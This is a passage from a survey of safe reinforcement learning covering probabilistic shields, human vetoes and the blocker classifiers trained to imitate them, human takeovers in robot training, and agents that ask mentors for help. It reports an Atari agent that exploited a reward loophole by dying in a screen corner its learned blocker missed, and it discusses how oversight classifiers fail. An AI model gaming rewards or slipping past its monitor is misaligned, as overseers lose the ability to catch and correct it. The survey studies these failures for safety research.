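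*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with more human knowledge. It assumes that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes.

Designers have to decide how the shield treats uncertainty. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% and permits it. The robust shield doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones, so it may block safe actions indefinitely.

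At the start of training, a robust shield rates nearly every action as too risky, so it falls back on permitting any action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Those estimates are not yet based on any experience, so the shield has the least basis for choosing between actions in the phase its designers may consider the most cautious.

Brorholt and colleagues solve the problem of missing data by having the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and take a random action from the full list, including those the shield would block. When they restricted the random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five tasks. The method can reduce accidents during training, but it is unsuitable where a single blocked action could be fatal.

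In one task, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that could pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy had a 99.2% chance of an unsafe episode. With the adaptive shield, the chance was about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a shield given the true probabilities. But uncertainty about those probabilities lowered the adaptive agent's average reward to 8.27, compared with 19.86 for the agent whose shield was given them.

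Robust shields did not always produce safer policies. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early on. Because the agent had flown this route so often, the shield rated it as relatively safe and kept the agent on it, even when a less familiar route might have been safer. The final policy had about an 8% chance of an unsafe episode, above the 5% threshold. Most of the time, the shield could find no action that met the threshold, so it used its fallback.

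The horizon also mattered a great deal. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then followed its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked at least 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. Near the gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. An expert who knows how long a danger can take to develop can help set the horizon, even without knowing the probabilities.

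Changing the shield during training also disrupts learning. In three of the tasks, the agent's reward dropped for a while after an update because the shield now blocked actions the agent had learned to rely on. The usual convergence argument requires the shield to stay the same, so it does not apply until the updates stop.

### When the agent cannot see its exact state

The shields described so far require knowing which state the agent is in, but a robot with limited sensors may only be able to narrow its location to several places. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute shields for this case. After each move, the program works out every state the robot could have reached and removes those that do not fit the robot's latest observation. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every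 remaining state.

This requires knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. But the number of sets the shield may have to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. A grid of 20 cells has more than a million possible sets. Carr and colleagues divide the problem into smaller parts, compute a shield for each, and permit only the actions that all the shields accept. In one maze with 401 states, computing a single shield ran out of time, while the divided version took about 27 minutes.

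The guarantee fails if the model has the wrong structure. In one maze, the robot usually moves one cell but sometimes slips and moves two. If the designers leave the slip out of the model, the robot's true position may drop out of the set of possible positions that the program tracks when the robot slips. The shield then checks the next move from the wrong positions and may permit a move into a trap. If the robot's observations are the same at its true position and the tracked ones, the error can persist.

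Better probability estimates cannot fix this, because the model leaves out the slip entirely. Adding a slip that never happens only enlarges the set of possible positions and makes the shield more cautious. Designers who are unsure whether the robot can slip should therefore include it, but if they include too many such possibilities, the shield may block every move.

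## Human vetoes during training and classifiers that imitate them

A shield needs a written rule and a model of the world. Someone who can write neither may still recognise a bad move just before the agent makes it, as a driving instructor does, and block it. The person's judgement replaces the shield, but this takes up their time.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) described a way to add vetoes to any learning algorithm. In its example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. If the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer blocks the action, tells the agent that it is still in the same cell, and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent can't distinguish a veto from an ordinary bad result, so it learns from both in the same way.

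They also worked out how much the overseer has to know. Suppose the overseer can estimate the long-term value of each action to within β, and vetoes any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one. The overseer then never vetoes the best action, because errors of up to β in two estimates can make it look at most 2β worse than another action. An allowed action can be at most 4β worse than the best, with 2β coming from the veto threshold and 2β from the errors. If the best action is worth 100 and stepping into lava is worth 0, the overseer will always veto the lava if every error is below 25. An overseer with only rough estimates can therefore stop the worst mistakes, provided they are much worse than the alternatives. The proof covers one action followed by perfect play, so many slightly bad actions can still add up to a large loss.

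Abel and colleagues used programs in place of human overseers, because watching an agent throughout its training is so much work.

### Training a classifier to take over

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human vetoes with real people and looked for a way to let them stop watching. Their scheme, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), counts an action as catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, hitting a pedestrian would be catastrophic for a car that is learning to drive, but driving slowly would not.

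At each step, the overseer sees the current state and the action the agent proposes. The overseer lets acceptable actions through. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the usual reward. A computer records each state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

The researchers then train a blocker on these records. Once it predicts the overseer's decisions well on records it wasn't trained on, it replaces the person as the agent's supervisor. In the experiments, a person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to react. The blocker then supervised the agent for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

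The blocker scores each proposed action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the task. Their blocker learned only when to block, so after a block, either it used a substitute action that a person had specified in advance or the agent had to choose again.

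### Three Atari games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The agent was not supposed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shoot its own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, or lose a life on the first level of *Road Runner*, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches it. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

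With HIRL, the agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The *Pong* blocker also worked on agents it had not seen during training, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all the agents mastered the game. A blocker can therefore be reused with agents other than the one whose mistakes it learned from. But the *Pong* rule is very simple, since it depends only on where the paddle is.

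### Why penalties alone did not work

The agent receives a penalty whenever it proposes a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues tested whether these penalties eventually make the blocker unnecessary, using agents that had a human overseer at first and then received penalties with no one blocking them. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could get in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped completely in any of the three games.

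In *Pong*, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer receives penalties for entering it. Its network keeps adjusting to other experiences, and eventually the agent tries the zone again. Even after one agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

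To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often a trained HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe that the blocker then stopped. While the agent was still learning, it made 0.012 attempts per episode. The rate rose to 0.079 when they made it always choose its most probable action. It fell to 0.003 when they stopped the learning instead, and to zero when they did both. Random choices explain some of the attempts, but most came from continued learning, so the blocker has to stay for as long as the agent keeps learning.

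### A profitable way to die

*Road Runner* has a loophole that learning agents often find. If the agent dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. Any death the blocker fails to recognise may therefore earn the agent a reward. Random exploration eventually produces such a death, and the learning algorithm reinforces whatever led to it, without the agent having to plan it.

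An early version of the blocker seemed to work, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker could still stop the usual version of this trick, but presumably failed here because the agent looked so different at the top of the screen.

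The researchers then examined the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

This repair took little effort, but it came after the deaths. Testing the blocker on held-back frames could not have given much warning, because those frames came from the first hours of play, before the agent had learned to go to the corner. The researchers cleaned the labels by reviewing episodes and looking for frames where the blocker disagreed with the person. The second check can find occasional slips, but not a danger that the overseer missed every time, because the two would not disagree about it. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further oversight periods as the agent's behaviour changes.

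The *Road Runner* blocker was tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 20 units after its image-processing layers. A modern classifier might well have recognised the corner death, but the agent would still gain from every mistake the classifier made and have millions of frames in which to find one.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time with a simple formula:

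C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the blocker. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is about 15,900 seconds, or a little over four hours.

The total was this low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided the zone this well from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken the overseer 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

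Building a blocker therefore takes much more human time for a careful agent than for a reckless one, although the careful agent may still need one because its caution may not carry over to a new environment. It also takes a lot of human time when the danger is hard to reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that the agents of the time might need 100 million frames to see every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

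Better classifiers can reduce N. If 12 examples were enough instead of 120, the 110 days would become 11. A human judgement can't take much less than a tenth of a second, and even at that speed the careful agent would need 14 days of oversight with 120 examples.

The largest factor is ρ. Designers could lower it by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes, but each additional attempt gives a tired overseer another chance to miss one. Training such an agent in a simulator avoids that risk if a good enough simulator exists. The overseer could instead take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but the agent would then need a reliable way to ask for help, which the next section covers.

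### Dangers that someone can stop at the last moment

The researchers chose catastrophes that were "locally avoidable", meaning that the agent could still avoid them just before they happened. For example, a *Pong* paddle about to enter the forbidden zone only has to move up. The overseer needs to recognise the danger and know one action that averts it, but doesn't have to be good at the game.

Losing a point in *Pong* is harder to prevent. By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to reach it, and the mistake that lost the point may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. A shield finds such mistakes by searching backwards from the accident through its model. An overseer would have to recognise the mistake by intuition, in under a second, while the position still looked harmless, and the blocker would then have to learn to recognise it from a single image.

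Driving involves both kinds of danger. An instructor can brake for a pedestrian, but may have no way to intervene once the car has entered an icy bend too fast. The researchers could also slow *Pong* down for the overseer, which is impossible with a physical event such as an object falling.

### Robots that learn from takeovers

Since 2024, researchers have used human intervention mainly to train robot arms. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watches the arm and, when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, takes control with a 3D mouse. After a few movements, the operator hands control back.

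Unlike in HIRL, the operator here does not approve actions in advance. The robot acts until the operator steps in, so the first moments of a mistake have to be harmless. Luo and colleagues ensured this with a low-level controller they designed to be safe even when the learning algorithm tries random actions. The takeovers mostly serve to show the robot what works.

HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot earns a reward only when a classifier labels the task complete. The system stores human corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, so a few minutes of human control have a large influence. Because the robot still learns from reward, it can find better movements than the operator's.

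The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling a shelf and using two arms to fit a timing belt. The robot succeeded in all 100 test trials of each individual task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took six hours. The share of steps under human control fell to zero as training went on. Imitation learners, most of them trained with the same amount of demonstrations and corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7%.

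Without corrections, the robot inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations. Luo and colleagues used demonstrations alone for one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, because corrections during the movement were impractical.

Other groups have since used HIL-SERL as a baseline on their own tasks and reported lower success rates. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let objects move up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and did not restrict the robot's rotation. HIL-SERL never succeeded without help in their hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Its original perfect scores therefore depended partly on how tightly the designers had limited the robot's exploration.

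### When the operator's corrections are poor

In a knot-hanging task, Zhao and colleagues found that operators acted consistently when picking up the knot but inconsistently in states that required precision. Their method, SiLRI, estimates the average human action in each state and how much those actions vary. The robot must stay close to the average where people agree, but has more freedom to follow its own estimate of what earns reward where they don't. SiLRI learned to hang the knot with 100% success after an hour, while an imitation learner's success rate fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated.

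They also compared a skilled operator, who took 99 steps to complete a pushing task, with an unskilled one, who took 125. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across the two operators, compared with 63% for the imitation learner, whose results varied more. With only two operators, this is weak evidence about people in general.

*BEE* (2026) distinguishes more finely, between the components of a single correction. An operator might always lift the gripper to the same height but approach from different sides. The method keeps the robot close to the human correction only in the directions where corrections are consistent. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, it averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the better of two rival methods.

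A takeover also suggests that the robot had just done something wrong. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses this signal to correct the robot's estimates for whole stretches of behaviour. Compared with HIL-SERL, the method raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%.

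*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the estimated value of up to ten actions, or one second of robot movement, before each takeover. Operators can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which gives it the value of failing for the rest of the episode, so the robot learns to avoid whatever leads there. This lets a person tell an agent directly about a trap, but the robot has to reach the state before anyone can mark it, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. On five tasks, the robots reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished at 91.7% to 100%.

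Rewarding a robot for the operator's corrections can teach it to make the mistakes that led to them. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, give a bonus to actions taken during a takeover so that the robot will explore similar ones. Reinforcement learning normally passes value back from later states to the actions that led to them, so the bonus would also reach the mistakes that caused the takeover. They therefore keep two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the other leaves it out and is the only one used to pass value backwards. In simulation, the version without this separation did worse as the bonus grew.

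Developers have also used takeovers to train much larger models. In *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence (2025) trained a robot model on demonstrations, its own attempts and expert takeovers. The robot folded laundry in real homes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed them and roughly halved its failures. These figures cover the whole method, so the contribution of the takeovers alone is unclear.

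### Replacing the operator again

Operators controlled the robot for a third to a half of all training steps in several of these HIL-SERL comparisons, so researchers returned to HIRL's idea of training a substitute for the human. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the robot's progress. If progress stalls for long enough, the model looks up a similar past failure, finds a good state that the robot later reached, and steers the robot towards it. On five tasks, human control fell from 34.3% of steps with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, and average success rose from 81% to 88%.

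*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses one successful demonstration to correct the robot automatically. Its system, AutoSERL, reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. But in another group's comparison, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), AutoSERL averaged 73.67% success and still needed human control for 14.29% of steps. In one run, the gripper closed without catching a ring, and AutoSERL returned the empty gripper to the demonstrated path and continued.

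Lin and colleagues' system learns when to let the robot act, when to guide it back to a demonstrated path and when to run a program built from ready-made movements. The system regularly makes the robot work unaided for a while to see how much the robot has learned. It averaged 89.67% success with a person in control for 0.77% of steps, while HIL-SERL averaged 83.67% success with a person in control for 54.03% of steps.

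However, the robot did not become independent that quickly. Automatic assistance and human control together still accounted for 56.04% of training steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks tested without the program of ready-made movements, so that program had to supply most of the help an operator would have given.

Lin and colleagues' automatic assistance also does a different job from HIRL's blocker. It helps when the robot is making no progress, while a person remains available to override the robot for safety. The person intervenes mainly in the early stages, when the untrained robot may enter unsafe states. The 0.77% measures how often that person had control and excludes the time they had to spend watching. Lin and colleagues still rely on a person to recognise a catastrophe in time, which is the task Saunders and colleagues most wanted to automate.

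### What a missing veto means

HIRL's blocker learns from both the overseer's vetoes and the actions they let through, and it treats every action that got through as safe. But the overseer may have let an action through because they were distracted, too slow, or unable to see where it would lead. Someone overseeing a software agent, for example, may click through its approval prompts without reading them.

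Overseers sometimes choose not to intervene when an agent makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that intervening at every small mistake made the robot dependent on help, so they gave their operators a procedure for when to intervene. A classifier that treated every action without an intervention as approved would learn to approve those small mistakes.

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people take over from robots. Eight participants supervised simulated robots on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers compared the value of each action the robot chose with the value of the best available action, and the ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person had taken over at that step. Takeovers usually followed a period in which the robot had stopped making progress. So on these tasks, we can infer very little about an action from the lack of a takeover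 at that step. People guarding against danger might respond more quickly to a single bad action, but the study did not test this.

Even when an overseer is perfectly attentive, vetoes alone may not teach an agent to do its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulated a lunar lander with an overseer that stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only to avoid being stopped did so by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

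They explain this by considering all the policies that lead to the fewest possible interventions. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy remains. But if the overseer stops only one bad action, a huge number of policies remain, including many useless ones, and the vetoes give no basis for choosing among them.

Their method, RIFT, chooses among these policies by keeping the agent close to a policy it already has, such as one learned from demonstrations. It minimises the number of interventions plus ω times the KL divergence from that policy. Suppose the lander makes a single choice, and its existing policy descends too fast 50% of the time, lands gently 40% and hovers 10%. The overseer always stops the fast descent. An agent that avoids vetoes but otherwise chooses as randomly as possible would land half the time and hover half the time. With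 a very small ω, RIFT keeps the existing policy's 4-to-1 preference for landing over hovering, so it lands 80% of the time and hovers 20%.

The choice of ω also affects safety. With ω at 0.5, the same agent would still choose the fast descent about 12% of the time, because its old habits partly offset the veto. With ω at 0.1, it would do so less than once in 20,000 choices.

In the simulations, RIFT did better than training only to avoid interventions, especially when interventions were rare or uninformative. It was also more robust when the overseer reacted late, missed some bad actions or stopped some good ones. The overseers were programs, so the results don't show how well RIFT would work with human overseers.

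The theory also identifies a kind of unsafe action that an overseer may never veto, one that leads to a state from which some later intervention is unavoidable. In these simulations, an intervention only ends the attempt. But if a real catastrophe could not be averted at the last moment, the overseer would already have allowed the action that led to it.

RIFT can supply only the task knowledge already in its starting policy. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues gave it a starting policy trained only on the overseer's interventions. That policy completed the task nearly half the time, and further training with RIFT barely changed its success rate.

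## Agents that decide when to ask a mentor

An overseer with a veto has to watch every action, because the agent gives no sign of when it is about to do something dangerous. If the agent can tell when it needs help, the person can do other work until it asks. When asked, the person acts as a mentor, either showing the agent what to do in the current state or taking the next action for it.

A mentor only has to act safely, whereas an overseer has to recognise when the agent proposes a dangerous action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may avoid some disasters only because the sequence of actions leading to them is too complicated to stumble into, and that they might not recognise the danger if an agent began such a sequence. Cohen and colleagues prefer vetoes where people can reliably recognise danger, because a veto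 interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

Asking works only if the agent recognises unfamiliar situations. If it mistakes one for a familiar situation, it won't ask and will act unsupervised. If everything looks unfamiliar to it, it needs as much supervision as before.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated, and they designed Mentee in response. Mentee explores only by handing control to the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

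Mentee has beliefs about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor acted for the next m steps. This expected information gain, V, is the average KL divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones. Mentee then calculates

min(1, ηV/m),

where η is a constant that the designers choose. It takes a weighted average of this quantity over all values of m, including bursts that could have begun a few steps earlier, and asks with that probability.

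Suppose the only unknown is how often a lever pays out, and every rate is equally likely at first. The first pull has an expected information gain of about 0.19 nats. After 100 pulls, half of which paid out, the next pull has an expected gain of about 0.005 nats, so the agent has much less reason to ask a mentor.

The same thing happens over Mentee's lifetime. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can only learn a finite amount. Its probability of asking must therefore fall to zero, because if it kept returning to some fixed level above zero, Mentee would gain information without limit. By then, Mentee can accurately predict what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would know this and switch. Its expected future reward therefore comes to match or exceed the mentor's, provided that the true world and the mentor's policy are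 among the possibilities it considers and that its planning horizon stays bounded.

The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than both the mentor and three agents designed to become optimal everywhere, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 6.7% of steps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, although this mentor knew where every trap was.

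The guarantee has two gaps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The theorem also compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current situation. If Mentee has already wrecked a car, the mentor would do no better from there, so Mentee still meets the standard.

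### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter deal with the first gap by making the agent pessimistic whenever it acts for itself. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

Suppose the agent has three models, with probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. A familiar route is worth 0.6 in all of them. An untried shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and nothing in the third. With β at 95%, the agent keeps the first two models and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β at 98%, it must also keep the third model, so it takes the familiar route.

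An agent this cautious would rarely explore, so it also needs a reason to ask the mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it asks the mentor. It also asks whenever every available plan is worth zero in some model it has kept.

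The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event within a chosen class of computational complexity, Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model of the world. The constant c is the relative weight of a twin model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. As with the twin hypotheses in the argument about imitating people, no data from before the event can separate the two models. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin, and any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must then do something else or ask the mentor.

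This protection applies even if the designers never described or thought of the event. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns a much higher probability to the true model when it starts acting. If this raises w to one half, the required β falls to 99.9995%.

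The agent still comes to match the mentor, and its probability of asking still falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor without breaking precedent. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. However, the theorem does not limit how long any of this takes, and the full calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The agent also avoids beneficial unprecedented events, because the proof does not distinguish them from disasters.

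### An advisor who only has to be sane

Kosoy bounds both the agent's losses and the number of times it asks for help, by assuming more about the mentor and the world. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or delegate the next action to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a best long-term action with probability greater than some ε.

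The first condition lets the agent learn what is dangerous from the advisor's behaviour. In Heaven or Hell, the agent cannot tell which of two actions is fatal. If it delegates once and the advisor goes left, it can rule out every world in which left is fatal, because a sane advisor would never go left there. The agent could not safely learn this by trying an action itself.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It periodically picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action in the current state under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses whose probability has become very low, since one far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise make it delegate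 forever.

The second condition lets the agent outperform the advisor. An advisor who takes the best action only once in a hundred times has still shown that it is safe, and the agent can then take it every time. Kosoy proves a bound on the agent's average loss that falls with the fourth root of the planning horizon, and a bound on the number of delegations that rises with it. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore divides the first bound by ten and multiplies the second by ten. Both bounds grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. The proof also allows only finitely many states, so it doesn't cover worlds with infinitely many, where an agent might never meet the same state twice.

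### Many small risks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows unlimited states and does not require the agent to calculate the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Small risks therefore add up, as they do when a shield approves each step separately.

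The agent's chance of survival therefore has to approach the mentor's over the whole run, and a small average loss per step is not enough. The agent never observes these probabilities, just as a driver who gets home safely does not find out whether the chance of a crash was one in ten or one in a million. Its only feedback is what the mentor would do, which it learns by asking.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the agent asks less and less often, catastrophe becomes nearly certain in some worlds as the run gets longer, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. To construct such a world, they divide the range of possible situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. The agent cannot infer the safe action in one section from the safe action in another.

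Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent acts a million times but asks the mentor only 100 times. It must guess in at least 99% of the sections. If the rate at which risk can change is 1, a wrong guess has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and one in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes roughly 495,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

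This construction relies on a mentor whose behaviour follows no overall pattern. The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of learnable policies. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "brake when the obstacle is closer than d", where the distance d is unknown, has a VC dimension of 1. In the construction, the VC dimension is as large as the number of sections. When the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires some randomness in which situations arise. An adversary may choose the situations if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

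### Asking when nothing similar has come up

The agent also has to know when the mentor's earlier answers still apply. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that advice given in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In situation s, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action the mentor chose in s′ differs from its chance with the mentor's action for s by at most a constant L times the distance between s and s′.

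In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, so a doctor's advice about one should suit the other. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the system has to represent the two spots as far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the details of this representation, but it must be able to measure the distance from the current situation to the nearest relevant one in its past.

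In the 2025 version of the algorithm, an ordinary learning program predicts what the mentor would do. The agent compares its current situation with the earlier unfamiliar situations in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the learning program.

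Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the program predicts that the mentor would brake. The most similar past situation is 0.02 away, but the mentor steered in it. The nearest situation in which the mentor braked is 0.3 away, so the agent asks. Because the rule requires a nearby example of the same action, a wrong prediction adds at most L times the threshold to the risk. The learning program also limits the number of wrong predictions, so the total extra risk is limited.

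### Earning reward without a second chance

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether asking a mentor could also secure high reward in a world with irreversible actions and no resets. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. They measure regret by comparing two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent loses reward at every later step. Unlike Mentee's standard, this measure still counts that loss even if the agent does the best it can in Hell.

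The proof splits the agent's loss into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the part that comes from taking worse actions in the states the agent does reach. Plaut and colleagues limit the first part by reusing the result about catastrophe. Their agent never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so its behaviour does not depend on how catastrophe is defined. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation.

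This guarantee applies to the chance of moving into any given set of states. If the total extra risk over T steps is at most R, the agent's probability of being in any set of states stays within R of the mentor's at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most about TR by being in worse states, plus at most R by taking worse actions. R shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the total regret is sublinear in T. The number of queries is also sublinear.

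When a point in n-dimensional space describes each situation, both bounds grow in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The exponent is below 1 for every n, but only barely when n is large. The agent has to ask about enough situations to leave one near every place it might go, and halving the distance threshold multiplies the number it may need by 2ⁿ. This is a factor of 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten.

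Ignoring constants, the formula gives a query rate over a million steps of about 3% in one dimension, 53% in ten and 93% in a hundred. Reaching a rate of 1% takes 100 million steps in one dimension and 10^44 in ten. These are upper bounds, so a real agent may need to ask far less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the need to ask, because the agent currently learns only from its queries.

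### Mediocre and unsafe mentors

Mentee and the pessimistic agent lose little if their mentor is safe but mediocre, because both can use the rewards they receive to learn to improve on what the mentor does. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward, as long as the advisor sometimes takes the best action. The agent of Plaut and colleagues receives no information about rewards, so the theorem about it guarantees only that it will do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor always takes a slow but safe road, the agent cannot learn that another road is faster.

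The guarantees weaken if the mentor is sometimes unsafe. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the agent's chance of survival is close to the mentor's. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe during the run, the agent's chance can be slightly higher. If the mentor takes a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each of 100,000 steps, its chance of survival is only about one in 22,000, so a guarantee of coming close to that is worthless. Plaut and colleagues recommend avoiding a high-stakes application if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

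Cohen and Hutter's theorem stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it. Suppose the mentor, a technician, switches off an alarm and nothing bad follows. Switching off the alarm is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The theorem still protects against a separate disaster that has never happened.

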